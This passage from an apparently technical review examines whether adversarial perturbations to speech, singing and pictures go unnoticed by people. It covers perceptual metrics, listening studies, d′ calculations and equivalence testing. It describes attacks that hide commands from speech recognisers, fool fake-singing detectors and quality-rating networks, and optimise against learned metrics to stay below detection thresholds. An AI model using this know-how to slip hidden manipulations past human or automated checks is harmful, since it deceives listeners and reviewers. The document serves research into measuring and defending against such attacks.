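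Before doing so, STOI discards every short frame in which the clean speech is more than 40 dB below its loudest frame. This suits a measure of intelligibility, because near-silent frames contain no words, but it also removes pauses, where people hear a perturbation most easily. In the earlier example of a 70 dB vowel followed by a pause, lowering the room noise from 30 to 29 dB would make STOI ignore nearly all of the pause and any hiss in it. STOI also works at 10,000 samples a second, so it misses anything above 5,000 Hz.

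ViSQOL (Virtual Speech Quality Objective Listener) compares spectrograms and converts their similarity into a mean opinion score. Hines and colleagues designed it mainly for internet calls and tested it on call faults, background noise and noise reduction. Early versions made the opposite error to STOI. *ViSQOL v3* (Chinen, Lim and colleagues, 2020) explains that when the clean recording was almost silent, adding noise too faint to hear produced a very low similarity. The new version ignores differences below a floor.

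Chinen and colleagues also found that for audio unlike the training data, such as speech compressed to very low data rates, greater similarity to the reference audio sometimes led to a lower predicted rating. They reduced this problem by fitting the training data less closely, but warn that the ratings may not be meaningful for audio very different from what ViSQOL was designed for. Audio with adversarial perturbations may be that different.

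| Metric | What it predicts | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| PESQ | Quality rating | Telephone speech |
| STOI | Words understood | Noisy and noise-reduced speech |
| ViSQOL | Quality rating | Internet calls, background noise, noise reduction |
| DPAM | "Same" or "different" | Ordinary distortions near the just noticeable difference |
| CDPAM | Relative similarity | The same kinds of distortion, including strong ones |

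DPAM's prediction is the closest to a detection rate, but only for listeners who can compare the clip with the original. None of the five predicts whether someone who hears only the altered clip will find it suspicious.

### The neural perceptual threat model

*Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi, 2020) uses a learned metric to define which changes an attacker may make. It starts from an ideal definition that allows any change with d* ≤ ε*, where d* is the true perceptual distance between the two pictures and ε* is the distance at which people begin to see a difference. This threshold may vary from picture to picture.

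Nobody can calculate d*, so the neural perceptual threat model replaces it with LPIPS. An altered picture x̃ counts as a successful attack if the classifier misclassifies it and d(x, x̃) ≤ ε. Laidlaw and colleagues leave out the fitted weights and take the square root of the total, so a distance of 0.5 on their scale equals 0.25 in the formula above with every weight set to 1.

To check the metric against human judgement, the study tested seven attacks, each at a small, a medium and a large limit. Participants recruited online saw one picture for a second, a blank screen for a quarter of a second, and a second picture for a second, then had to say whether the pictures were the same or different. They gave about 14,000 answers on 2,800 pairs, and called identical pictures different 4.1% of the time. The table shows how often they called an altered picture different from the original.

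| What the attack limits | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 7% | 11% | 39% |
| L2 | 8% | 12% | 51% |
| Change in the JPEG-compressed form | 6% | 16% | 51% |
| Movement of pixels | 8% | 17% | 37% |
| Change of colours | 14% | 42% | 75% |
| LPIPS (0.25, 0.5, 1), search method A | 7% | 9% | 25% |
| LPIPS (0.25, 0.5, 1), search method B | 14% | 27% | 45% |

For each attack and limit, the researchers compared the average LPIPS distance with the share of "different" answers. The correlation was 0.94 when they calculated LPIPS with AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. L2 did worse than LPIPS, even when they calculated LPIPS with an untrained network.

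This is good evidence that LPIPS can put very different kinds of change on roughly the same scale, which norms can't do. But the correlation is between averages, and some of it comes from comparing small limits with large ones, so it doesn't show how well LPIPS predicts whether people will notice a change in a particular picture. People also saw the pictures briefly and one after another, which made the task harder than a side-by-side comparison.

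Laidlaw and colleagues then trained classifiers to withstand changes limited by LPIPS and tested them on the other five kinds of attack, which the training had not included. On photographs from 100 categories, one of these classifiers correctly classified 32.5% of pictures whichever of the five attacks was used, compared with 12.3% for a classifier trained on L2 changes and 0.5% for one trained on L∞ changes. The LPIPS-trained classifier was less accurate on unaltered pictures than an ordinary classifier, at 72.6% compared with 89.1%. Search method B, with LPIPS as its limit, still reduced the LPIPS-trained classifier's accuracy to 2.4%.

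On a second set of pictures (small thumbnails in ten categories), the equivalent classifier correctly classified 21.9% of pictures under every attack tested. But the training had not strictly enforced the LPIPS limit, and when the researchers enforced it, the figure fell to 5.8%. They think the loose enforcement had in effect allowed larger changes during training. Much of the benefit on the thumbnails therefore seems to have come from training on changes beyond the stated limit, so this result is weak evidence that the limit matches human perception.

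These results apply to the classifiers of 2020, but as *Position* noted, even norm-bounded changes were still a largely unsolved problem in 2025.

### What happens when an attacker optimises against the metric

These metrics learned from people's judgements of distortions such as blur, compression and background noise. An attacker can search all possible changes for one that fools the AI system but has a small distance under the metric. If the metric underestimates how noticeable some changes are, the search will tend to find them. A masking model has the same weakness wherever its threshold is too high. A learned metric may be more exposed, because it is itself the kind of neural network that adversarial inputs fool.

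The table above contains some evidence of this. Methods A and B had the same LPIPS limits but searched differently, and people noticed their changes at very different rates. At a limit of 0.5, people called the pictures different 9% of the time for A and 27% of the time for B. With the 4.1% false alarm rate, the formula from the first section gives a d′ of roughly 0.4 for A and 1.1 for B. People noticed A's changes about as often at a limit of 1 as B's at 0.5. B was also the stronger attack, succeeding 98% of the time at the medium limit against a classifier trained to resist it, compared with 69% for A.

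This comparison doesn't prove the objection, because the limit is only a maximum. If method A's pictures were further below the limit on average than method B's, LPIPS would partly account for the difference. Laidlaw and colleagues call method B's pictures imperceptible, which is hard to reconcile with 27% against 4.1%.

Learned metrics have some known blind spots. An early version of DPAM, which used a network trained only to classify everyday sounds, had a rank correlation of 0.00 with ratings of the restored high frequencies. Manocha and colleagues suggest that the network had learned to ignore those frequencies because classifying sounds didn't require them. If an attacker put a perturbation there, the metric might assign it a small distance even if listeners could hear it.

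Errors in the other direction are likely too. A perturbation that makes AlexNet misclassify a picture has to change its activations, and LPIPS is calculated from those activations. The LPIPS distance could therefore be large for a change that nobody can see.

The LPIPS distance also depends on the network used to compute it. Laidlaw and colleagues found that distances from AlexNet tended to be about twice those from ResNet-50. When the classifier under attack also supplies the distance, its weaknesses affect both its answer and the limit on how much the input may change. Laidlaw and colleagues avoided at least this problem in their main tests by using a separate network, AlexNet, to measure distance.

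A better test of a metric would use inputs chosen to expose its errors. Laidlaw and colleagues mention one such method, the MAD competition. A program holds one measure constant and searches for the pictures that differ most on another, and people then look at the results. For sound, researchers could make pairs of altered clips with the same DPAM distance but very different amounts of energy above the masking threshold. If listeners noticed the alteration far more often in one clip of a pair than in the other, DPAM would be unsuitable for setting a limit.

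### Robust and certified metrics

One reply to the objection is to train the metric on the inputs that defeat it. Researchers would search for altered clips that the metric rates as close to the originals, ask listeners whether they hear a difference, add the answers to the training data and repeat. DPAM's procedure already chooses the strength of each distortion based on the listener's previous answers, but it takes the kind of distortion from a fixed list, whereas an adversarial version would choose the kind as well. This would require new listeners in every round, and a new search method might still find errors that earlier methods had missed.

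Another reply is to prove that a metric is stable. A certified metric would come with a guarantee, for example that changing either clip by an amount with norm r changes the distance by at most K × r, for a known number K. An attacker could not then use a tiny extra change to make a large distance small, and a tiny change to a clean clip could not produce a huge distance.

But such a guarantee doesn't show that the metric agrees with people. A metric that returned zero for every pair would be stable, yet it would classify even added shouting as inaudible. The guarantee also relies on a norm, so it treats a perturbation in a pause the same as one of the same size under a loud vowel. Researchers would still need listeners to establish that clips with small distances are hard to tell from the originals.

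Researchers could also require an altered clip to pass several checks, such as a masking threshold and two learned metrics built from different networks. This would help where the checks have different weaknesses. For example, a masking model covers pauses that STOI discards. Combining checks would help less where they share a weakness, as metrics trained on the same judgements may.

Any of these metrics can reduce the number of clips people have to hear, by ranking similar perturbations or rejecting obviously bad ones. To use a cut-off as a definition of "unnoticed", researchers would first have to measure how often listeners detect the perturbation in clips that score just below it, and those clips should come from attacks that optimise against the metric. The detection rate would also have to be similar across attacks, but it differed between methods A and B. SCOOTER, covered in a later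 section, compares several image metrics and a vision-language model with human raters.

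## What have listeners heard when they were tested?

To test listeners on altered speech, some researchers ask whether a clip sounds noisy, some have people choose between two clips, and others ask for a transcript or a quality rating. The same clip can pass one test and fail another. The clearest example is the 2019 study in which Qin and colleagues asked three questions about the same kinds of clip.

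### Three questions about the same clips

Qin and colleagues recruited 80 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, and gave each person one of three 20-round tasks. They asked listeners to wear headphones, let them replay the clips and did not tell them what the study was for. A few rounds had obvious answers, and the researchers excluded three people who got those wrong.

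The clips came from 100 audiobook recordings, each with a clean version and two altered ones. The researchers made the first altered version (the masked clip) using a masking threshold, and the second using Carlini and Wagner's 2018 method, which doesn't use a masking threshold. Both altered versions fooled the speech recogniser every time.

| Question and answer | Masked clips | Carlini and Wagner's method | No alteration |
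|---|---|---|---|
| Does this clip have background noise? "Yes" | 23% | 66% | 19% |
| Which of these two sounds more natural? Chose the clean clip | 66% | 82% | 50% (guessing) |
| Are these two identical? "No" | 24% | 76% | 15% |

The d′ formulas from the first section put these results on one scale. When listeners judged single clips, d′ was 0.14 for the masked clips and 1.29 for the others. When they chose between two clips, it was 0.58 for the masked clips and again 1.29 for the others.

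For the third question, the result depends on how we assume listeners reach their answer. The simplest method reuses the formula for single clips, counting "no" to an altered pair as a hit and "no" to an identical pair as a false alarm. For the masked clips, this gives z(24%) − z(15%) = 0.33. But this method doesn't account for the listener comparing two clips, when their impression of each varies from one hearing to the next.

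A differencing model takes this into account. It assumes that the listener compares the evidence from the two clips and says they differ if the gap is larger than some limit k, in either direction. If Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve below x, then:

false alarms = 2Φ(−k/√2)

hits = Φ((d′ − k)/√2) + Φ((−d′ − k)/√2)

A false alarm rate of 15% gives k = 2.04, and a hit rate of 24% then gives d′ = 0.96.

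| Task | Masked clips | Carlini and Wagner's method |
|---|---|---|
| Noise in a single clip | 0.14 | 1.29 |
| Choice between two clips | 0.58 | 1.29 |
| Identical or not, simple formula | 0.33 | 1.74 |
| Identical or not, differencing model | 0.96 | 3.0 |

### Why the task changes the result

A researcher could report a d′ of 0.14 (close to zero) or 0.96 (a difference people often hear) for the same masked clips, depending on the task. The first task tests whether a clip sounds natural on its own, and the other two test whether people can tell it from the original.

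Signal detection theory predicts the same d′ for the first two tasks if listeners use the same evidence in both. The results for Carlini and Wagner's method match this prediction, but for the masked clips, d′ is four times as high when listeners choose between two versions. The wording of the first question may be one reason. It gave static, echoing and people talking as examples of noise, but a perturbation hidden under a voice may sound more like a slight roughness in the voice itself. Listeners who hear both versions can prefer the smoother one without calling anything noise.

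Chance may also have contributed. If the researchers divided the people and clips evenly, each percentage for single clips and for pairs is based on about 170 answers. In that case, the gap between 0.14 and 0.58 is only about twice its standard error.

The third task gives the highest figures under the differencing model, probably because it is less demanding. People can hear that two clips differ without knowing which is the original.

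The results also depend on which clips are compared. When Qin and colleagues paired the masked clips with clips made by Carlini and Wagner's method, listeners preferred the masked ones 83% of the time. Listeners preferred clean clips to the Carlini and Wagner clips 82% of the time, so the masked clips did about as well as clean ones on that test. But when listeners compared masked and clean clips directly, they chose the clean clip 66% of the time.

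### How obvious clips affect answers about clean ones

Qin and colleagues repeated the three tasks with clips that often still fooled the recogniser after simulated room echoes were added, which requires stronger perturbations. Listeners heard noise in all of the clips made without a masking threshold, in 83% of those made with one, and in 6% of the clean clips. They picked the clean clip over the masked one 89% of the time. The d′ for the masked clips is about 2.5 when listeners judged single clips and 1.7 when they compared pairs. Masking still helped, since listeners judged the masked version less distorted than the unmasked one 91% of the time.

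In the first round, the rate for clean clips had been 19%. Qin and colleagues' explanation is that the obviously altered clips made clean ones easier to recognise. Alternatively, the obvious clips may have changed what people were willing to call noise. After several clips with loud hiss, a faint rustle may not seem worth reporting.

Playing the masked clips from the first round again in the second would have helped to decide between the two explanations, but the researchers played only the room-proof kinds. If listeners had become less willing to say "noise", their "yes" rate for the masked clips would have fallen along with the rate for clean ones, from 23% to about 8% at a d′ of 0.14 and a false alarm rate of 6%. If clean clips had become easier to recognise, the rate for the masked clips could have stayed near 23%.

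If the second explanation is right, a researcher could cut the share of people who hear noise in an altered clip by two-thirds just by adding some very bad clips to the test. Readers could detect this only from the share of people who hear noise in clean clips.

Practice seems to have had a smaller effect. Over the 20 rounds of a task, listeners improved by only about 3% at telling altered clips from clean ones.

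### Masked clips with a stronger perturbation

In *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples*, Ettenhofer, Schulze and Pizzi (2023) asked 25 colleagues and friends similar questions. They attacked a different speech recogniser and limited the perturbation either by its L2 norm or by a masking threshold. Participants filled in a web survey on their own devices, and about two-thirds used headphones. Each person judged two examples of each kind of clip in each task, so every percentage in the table is based on 50 answers.

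| | Clean | L2 limit | Masked | Masked and room-proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Called a single clip clean | 82% | 14% | 36% | 6% |
| Called it identical to the original | 90% | 0% | 44% | 0% |
| Picked the original from a pair | – | 80% | 80% | 86% |
| d′, single clip | – | 2.0 | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| d′, choice between two | – | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.5 |

The results in the L2 column support the idea that hearing a difference is easier than identifying the original. In all 50 answers, listeners said that the clips differed from the originals, but when asked which clip was the original, they chose the wrong one 20% of the time.

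Listeners detected the masked clips much more easily than those of Qin and colleagues, with a d′ of 1.3 for single clips instead of 0.14. The masking model may be part of the reason. Ettenhofer and colleagues treated some maskers as noise, which hides more than a tone does, so their model allowed stronger perturbations. The test also made detection easier. The question mentioned artefacts and manipulations as well as noise, and the audio player showed a small waveform of each recording, which may have helped listeners see differences between two clips.

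Even so, the comparison between the L2 and masked clips is strong evidence for masking models. The signal-to-noise ratio averaged 22.7 dB under the L2 limit and 7.1 dB with masking. Relative to the speech, the masked perturbations had about 37 times as much power, yet listeners took more than twice as many of the masked clips for clean. When people ranked the four altered versions of a recording from best (1) to worst (4), the masked version had an average rank of 1.18 and the L2 version 2.58, the reverse of their order by signal-to-noise ratio.

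Ettenhofer and colleagues also asked each person to transcribe one clip and to note any words in the background. Everyone transcribed the speech correctly. Three people heard extra words, and none of the three had a clip that was only masked. One of them, who had a clip with the L2 limit, made out "please" from the hidden command "please open the door".

### What averages hide

In Ettenhofer and colleagues' test, 44% of answers were that the masked clip and the original were "identical". They write that 44% of participants could not tell the clips apart, but the number of participants depends on how those 22 answers were distributed. They could have come from 11 people who heard no difference either time, which would mean that nearly half the group could not hear the perturbation. They could also have come from 22 people who each missed one difference and heard the other, in which case everyone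 could hear it at least some of the time.

The same doubt applies to Qin and colleagues' finding that listeners chose the original 66% of the time. Every listener may have been right about two-thirds of the time, or a third of them may have always heard the difference while the rest guessed, which would give nearly the same total. In the second case, an organisation could hire people from that third to check recordings.

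A small average difference can also hide good listeners. Suppose 4% of people hear the perturbation in every masked clip and never raise a false alarm, while the other 96% hear nothing and say "noise" to a random fifth of all clips. Together they would report noise in 23% of altered clips and 19% of clean ones, as in the study. The same figures could also arise if everyone heard the perturbation in 5% of the altered clips.

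Pooling can also lower d′ when people differ in how readily they say yes. The cautious and trigger-happy listeners in the first section each had a d′ of 1. Their pooled answers have 67% hits and 33% false alarms, which gives a d′ of 0.9.

In *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?*, Schwarzer, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) added perturbations that made noise-removal software turn clear speech into gibberish. Fifteen audio and multimedia researchers at an industrial laboratory compared 12 five-second recordings with their altered versions. For this test, the team kept the perturbation 16 dB below a calculated masking threshold. The study took differences between listeners and between clips into account.

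Listeners were right 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Guessing would produce a score that high only about once in a hundred tests if the 180 answers were independent, but they were not. Each person answered 12 times, and everyone heard the same 12 recordings, so a faint click in one recording could raise everyone's score.

Schwarzer and colleagues therefore repeatedly resampled both listeners and recordings at random and recalculated the average score each time. The lower limit of the average was 47.8%, so they could not rule out that listeners were guessing. They call this preliminary support for imperceptibility and note that less cautious statistical tests might find that listeners did better than chance. Scores varied considerably between people and between recordings, so a perturbation that most people miss may still be audible to some listeners or in some recordings.

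It is also unclear what d′ the 59% represents. The paper calls the task ABX, but it describes the score as the share of pairs in which the listener correctly identified the altered clip, which could mean that listeners simply chose between two clips. A score of 59% gives a d′ of 0.3 for a choice between two clips but about 1 for ABX, because matching a third clip to one of the first two involves more comparisons and more chances for error.

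This study provides some evidence about the safety margins discussed in the section on masking. When the researchers listened to the audio themselves, they heard crackling from a perturbation 8 dB below the threshold, and it disappeared as they tightened the limit. The attack still worked with a margin of 16 dB, but its goal was to garble speech, which is easier than producing a sentence of the attacker's choice. When the researchers tried to make the software output a particular sentence, they heard at most a faint, robotic hint of that sentence.

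### Understanding the words and rating the quality

Schönherr and colleagues tested understanding and quality separately in 2018, and the results point in opposite directions.

In the first test, 22 people sat in a soundproofed room with headphones and typed what they heard. Each person heard nine clean clips, nine altered ones and three recordings of a perturbation alone, and could replay every clip. They got 12.59% of the words wrong in the clean clips and 12.61% in the altered ones. They made so many mistakes even with clean speech because none of them was a native speaker of English and the sentences were difficult.

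None of the listeners wrote down the hidden text. The few words they wrote that matched it were common ones, such as "is" and "the", that were also in the original sentences. Listeners also recognised no speech when they heard the perturbations alone, without the original speech to mask them.

This is good evidence that the perturbation did not interfere with the speech and that listeners could not understand the hidden command, but they may still have noticed something unusual.

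The second test used MUSHRA (Multiple Stimuli with Hidden Reference and Anchor), an ITU standard. The listener has the original recording, which is labelled, and several unlabelled versions of it. One is a copy of the original (the hidden reference), and another is a deliberately bad version (the anchor). The listener rates each version from 0 to 100. Someone who gives the hidden reference a low score has either heard a difference that does not exist or answered carelessly. According to *NasoVoce* (2026), which used MUSHRA to test a microphone worn on the nose, researchers consider the method more reliable than a mean opinion score because of the hidden reference.

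Schönherr and colleagues used three recordings each of speech, music and birdsong. Listeners rated the hidden original, three versions altered under a masking threshold with different tolerances, and an anchor altered without a threshold. The researchers excluded anyone who scored the hidden original below 90, or the anchor above 90, more than 15% of the time, which left 27 of 30 people.

These listeners gave the original 100 in almost every case and usually rated the altered versions lower. For one birdsong recording, however, many people gave the masked versions more than 80 and scored them much like the original. The version without a threshold came last for all nine recordings. Listeners did not clearly prefer any of the three tolerances. The strictest had a slightly higher average than the other two, but the difference was significant only when compared with the loosest.

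So the altered speech was as easy to understand as the original, but people who could compare the two usually heard that the altered version was worse. Schönherr and colleagues point out that an attacker's victims would not normally have the original. They did not ask listeners in either test whether an altered clip sounded suspicious on its own.

The MUSHRA test excludes people who cannot reliably recognise the original, so the remaining listeners probably hear better than average. This makes the test stricter on the altered clips, though the effect should be small because only three people were excluded.

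The anchor was also unusual because it was an altered clip without masking. *Entropy-Guided GRVQ for Ultra-Low Bitrate Neural Speech Codec* (2026), for example, instead uses the original with everything above 3.4 kHz removed, which makes it sound muffled. An anchor like that gives different studies a shared reference point. The unmasked clip shows whether masking helps, but a score of 60 on a scale with the unmasked clip as its anchor may not mean the same as 60 in another study.

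Researchers can learn something about detection from MUSHRA scores by counting how often each listener rates an altered version below the hidden original, but they can't get this count from average ratings alone. The count would be similar to the score from a test in which listeners choose between two clips.

### Tests from 2026

Recent attacks come with listening tests too, but several of these tests are harder to interpret than the one from 2019.

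*Escaping the Linearity Trap* (2026) is about computer-generated singing, altered so that software for detecting fakes classifies it as real. The perturbation could change any sample of the audio by at most a small fixed amount and had to avoid the quietest parts of the spectrogram. In the listening test, 20 volunteers with a background in music judged 300 altered clips, half over loudspeakers and half through headphones. They rated 85% of the clips as free of artefacts when they heard them alone. When they heard a clip alongside the original, with both labelled, they found no difference 75% of the time.

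The study reports no answers for unaltered singing, so we cannot calculate a false alarm rate or d′. If the volunteers had flagged 6% of unaltered clips, as in the second round of the 2019 study, d′ would be about 0.5. If they had flagged 19%, as in the first round, d′ would be slightly negative, meaning they flagged altered clips less often than unaltered ones. The rate is especially hard to guess because computer-generated singing can have faults of its own. The pairs were also labelled, so we cannot check whether someone who reported a difference really heard one.

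In *GhostWord* (2026), the alteration affects a single word. Twenty people heard 50 altered recordings and, for each one, either picked the altered word from three candidates or answered "None". They chose correctly 42.4% of the time, which the paper describes as only modestly above guessing.

How far above depends on what people did when they heard nothing odd. If they guessed among the three words, they must have recognised the altered word about 14% of the time to reach 42.4%. The figure is 23% if they guessed among all four options, and 42% if they always answered "None". The task tests whether people can locate an alteration, but someone may notice that a sentence sounds strange without knowing which word was altered.

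An attack on a quality-rating network was harder to hide. UTMOS is a neural network that predicts how listeners would rate a speech recording from 1 to 5. In *Attacking UTMOS*, Huang and Toda (2026) altered clear recordings to lower the predicted rating while trying to keep the sound the same, using an L2 distance to discourage large changes. Fourteen people rated 80 clips each. The originals averaged 4.46 and the best altered set 3.61, and every altered set was rated significantly lower than the originals. In that best set, the predicted rating had fallen only from 4.30 to 3.12. When the attack lowered the prediction below 1.4, listeners' ratings fell to 3.11 or lower.

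A likely reason is that lowering a predicted quality rating conflicts with keeping the change unnoticed. The rating should respond to faint noise, so many of the changes that lower it also make the recording sound worse. An attack on a speech recogniser exploits a mistake instead, because the recogniser should ignore faint noise.

Huang and Toda had more success in the other direction, making recordings that UTMOS still rated highly despite severe damage. This supports the earlier warning about attackers who optimise against a learned metric. They left these recordings out of the listening test, so the evidence of damage comes from PESQ, an older quality score, and from their own listening. For the recordings they did include, PESQ had a correlation of 0.96 with listeners' average ratings across the eight sets of clips. However, none of the attacks was designed to fool PESQ.

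Chen and Ghadiyaram tested their added voice at seven volumes instead of one, so they could see where people begin to notice it and where they begin to understand it. The first section gave results for two of these volumes. At the lower one, nobody understood all the words. People noticed a voice in 23% of ratings, but some of these may be false alarms, since the listeners tested in 2019 heard noise in clean clips about as often. At the highest volume with reported figures, people noticed the voice every time and understood all of it in 83% of ratings, and the model under test gave the false answer to 55% of questions.

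## What would show that nobody noticed?

Finding no statistically significant difference between people's answers to altered and clean inputs doesn't show that people can't tell them apart, because a small test can easily miss a real difference. Researchers often draw that conclusion anyway. The 23% and 19% of listeners who heard noise in Qin and colleagues' single clips did not differ significantly, but if each figure rests on about 170 answers, the true gap could plausibly be as large as 11 percentage points. The mistake is common elsewhere too. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, found the words "no effect" in 108 articles in a psychology journal, where the claim nearly always rested on a non-significant result.

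A score close to chance can also mislead. In *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025), 26 volunteers saw photographs of faces next to altered versions and could answer that the first was altered, the second was altered, or the two were the same. With the smallest changes, they identified the altered picture 35% of the time. The paper treats this as chance for three options and as proof that the pictures were indistinguishable.

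But "the same" was never the right answer, so someone who saw no difference and said so would score 0%, not 33%. If people chose "the same" half the time, they were right in 70% of the cases where they picked a picture, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The 35% could therefore come from people who saw no difference and guessed, or from people who often saw the change.

### Two one-sided tests

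An equivalence test starts from the opposite assumption, that the difference is large enough to matter, and requires evidence against it. The usual method is two one-sided tests (TOST). It comes from drug research, where a company may want to show that a cheaper drug works as well as an existing one.

1. Before collecting data, choose a limit Δ, so that any difference smaller than Δ is too small to matter.
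2. Test whether the data rule out a true difference of +Δ or more.
3. Test whether the data rule out a true difference of −Δ or less.
4. If both tests succeed at the 5% level, conclude that the true difference is between −Δ and +Δ.

This amounts to checking that the 90% confidence interval lies entirely within the limits. Lakens points out that no test can show that a difference is exactly zero, so the researcher has to choose the limits.

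Suppose listeners choose between a clean clip and an altered one, and the researcher sets limits of 45% and 55% correct. The lower limit matters because people who consistently pick the wrong clip can also hear a difference.

| 90% interval for accuracy | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| 47% to 53% | Within the limits, and no sign that people hear a difference |
| 51.2% to 54% | People hear a difference, but it is within the limits |
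| 46% to 58% | Undecided |
| 57% to 65% | People hear a difference, and it exceeds the limits |

A significance test would find "no significant difference" in both the first and third cases, but only the first case supports a claim that the change is imperceptible.

### How many answers it takes

If listeners either hear the difference or guess, 55% correct means that they hear it in 10% of trials. To show that accuracy is below 55%, a researcher needs enough answers for the test to succeed reliably when people really are guessing. The chance that it succeeds is called its power, and 80% is a common target. For a limit p₁ and a true accuracy p₀, the number of answers needed is approximately:

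n = [1.645 √(p₁(1 − p₁)) + 0.842 √(p₀(1 − p₀))]² / (p₁ − p₀)²

The 1.645 corresponds to the 5% level and the 0.842 to 80% power. With p₁ = 0.55 and p₀ = 0.5, the formula gives (0.818 + 0.421)² / 0.0025, or about 610 answers. The test then succeeds if no more than about 51.6% of them are correct. Ruling out accuracy below 45% as well, with the same power, takes about 850 answers.

Stricter limits quickly become expensive.

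| Limit on accuracy | Share of trials in which people hear the difference | d′ | Answers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20% | 0.36 | 150 |
| 55% | 10% | 0.18 | 610 |
| 52% | 4% | 0.07 | 3,900 |
| 51% | 2% | 0.04 | 15,500 |

These numbers hold only if people are just guessing. If their true accuracy is 52%, a test with 610 answers and a limit of 55% will succeed less than half the time, even though 52% is within the limit.

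Most of the listening tests in the previous section were too small to show that nobody noticed. Schwarzer and colleagues collected 180 answers, so even if exactly half had been correct, the 90% interval would have reached 56%.

### What an average can conceal

The calculation also treats every answer as independent. Real studies collect many answers from each listener, which makes it easier to miss the few people who hear well.

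Suppose that one person in ten always hears the perturbation and everyone else guesses. Average accuracy in the population is then 55%, so a test with a 55% limit should wrongly succeed only 5% of the time. But if the researcher recruits 20 people at random and collects 31 answers from each, the panel has a 12% chance of including nobody who hears it and a 27% chance of including just one, so the test wrongly succeeds about 20% of the time. Recruiting more people helps much more than collecting more answers from the same people.

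An average can also hide a single clip with an audible perturbation. If everyone hears the perturbation in one clip out of 30 and nobody hears it in the others, overall accuracy is 51.7%. Results for each clip would reveal the problem, because 20 people who are guessing will all be right about the same clip only once in a million times.

An average score can also hide learning. A listener who guesses for 80 rounds, getting half right, and then gets 75% of the last 20 right averages 55%, which doesn't reflect how well they did either at first or after practice. Researchers can check for learning by comparing the early and late rounds, although a short session won't show what someone might learn in a month.

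### SCOOTER's definition and method

Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, built equivalence testing into a standard procedure for judging altered pictures. They developed it for attacks that have no norm bound on the pixels, such as those that recolour parts of a photograph. Their definition of a successful attack has three conditions. People must still give the picture its original label, the machine must get it wrong, and the picture must be Δ-imperceptible:

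|E[R(x′)] − E[R(x)]| ≤ Δ

R is a person's rating of whether a picture looks modified, and E is the average. Altered pictures (x′) must get nearly the same average rating as clean ones (x) from the same collection, but they don't have to match an ideal of what looks natural. This matters because the clean pictures came from ImageNet, a set of labelled photographs, many of them old and of low quality.

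Each person saw one picture at a time and rated it definitely modified (−2), probably modified (−1), unsure (0), probably real (1) or definitely real (2). They rated 50 clean pictures and 50 altered ones, chosen at random, and did not necessarily see both versions of any picture. The test therefore measures whether altered pictures look natural on their own, not whether people can tell them from the originals.

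Fazlija and colleagues recruited people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and screened them in three stages.

- Colour vision: participants had to read five test images correctly, and one mistake excluded them. About 100 people failed, although all had said they were not colour-blind. Many never chose the option "I don't see a digit", so inattention may explain some of the failures.
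- Comprehension: after reading about common kinds of modification, participants had to pick the modified picture in at least five of six pairs. Nearly 120 people failed.
- Attention: six extra pictures appeared among the 100. Three were badly distorted, and three contained written instructions to choose a particular rating. Failing two of the six excluded a participant, and 25 people failed.

The comprehension pictures came from an ordinary photo editor, so participants did not learn from them to recognise any particular attack. But the participants knew they were looking for modified pictures, which makes them more like reviewers than casual viewers.

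### Six attacks that failed

The 346 people who passed every check rated six attacks, with between 50 and 74 people for each. The limit was Δ = 0.2.

| Attack | What the changes looked like | Altered pictures | Clean pictures | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemAdv | Subtle, greyish colouring | −1.06 | 0.92 | 1.98 |
| cAdv | Patches of distinctive colour | −1.67 | 0.92 | 2.59 |
| NCF | Strong recolouring of the whole picture | −1.69 | 1.03 | 2.72 |
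| DA | Altered edges, over-smooth textures, damaged lettering | −1.39 | 1.00 | 2.39 |
| AdvPP | Slightly sharpened edges, deformed backgrounds | −0.52 | 0.59 | 1.11 |
| ACA | A new picture loosely resembling the original | −1.16 | 0.72 | 1.87 |

All six attacks failed the equivalence test. A failed test can leave open whether people noticed, but here even the smallest gap was more than five times the limit, so they clearly did. A seventh attack, which Fazlija and colleagues tested separately, also failed, with a gap of 1.01.

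The ratings of clean pictures fell when the altered ones were harder to recognise. They averaged between 0.92 and 1.03 in the first four experiments, but 0.59 and 0.72 in the experiments with AdvPP and ACA. People also spent more than 8 seconds per picture in those two experiments, compared with about 6 in the others. Comparing the altered pictures' ratings across experiments is therefore risky. For example, SemAdv's altered pictures have a better rating than ACA's, but ACA has a smaller gap between the ratings of clean and altered pictures.

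These attacks may not always be so visible. The classifier under attack had been trained to resist small changes, so the attackers had to make larger ones. Against an ordinary classifier, the same methods might succeed with subtler changes. The results also cover only the altered pictures that fooled the classifier, which were 92% of attempts for NCF but just 8% for AdvPP.

### Where the limit of 0.2 comes from

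Fazlija and colleagues chose ±0.2 by simulation. They drew 50 million groups of 50 participants from each of the first three experiments and calculated each group's average rating of clean pictures. In the experiment with the widest spread, the averages ran from 0.75 to 1.11, or slightly less than 0.2 on either side of the overall average. They took this as the normal variation in ratings of clean pictures.

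This procedure measures how much average ratings vary between groups, but not how large a difference matters. Averages vary less between larger groups, so the procedure would set a stricter limit for groups of 200 than for groups of ten, even though a missed attack would have the same consequences.

A limit of 0.2 also allows some obviously altered pictures. Suppose that people rate 93% of the altered pictures just like clean ones, at 0.92 on average, and rate the other 7% as definitely modified. The average falls by about 0.2, which is roughly the limit. An attacker who needs only one picture to get through might accept those odds, but one who has to send a hundred without arousing suspicion would almost certainly fail.

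Medical researchers have a better way to choose limits, based on what patients report. *Making 'null effects' informative* gives the example of back pain, which patients rate by marking a 100 mm line. The smallest difference that counts as important is 9 mm, because that is where patients say they feel "slightly better" rather than the same. For altered inputs, a comparable limit would be the rating at which people start to report a picture or ask for a second opinion. An organisation could set a stricter limit if missed attacks would do serious harm.

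None of this affects the verdict on the six attacks, because their gaps were so large. The choice of limit will matter when an attack comes close to passing.

### Could a machine do the rating?

A SCOOTER study costs about £215 ($293) per attack. Fazlija and colleagues estimated that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, could rate all 2,966 pictures for about $4.90. They gave it instructions based on those for the human raters and showed it one picture at a time. They also calculated fifteen standard measures of the difference between each altered picture and its original, including LPIPS. TOPIQ, a neural network that scores image quality, matched people best overall of these measures.

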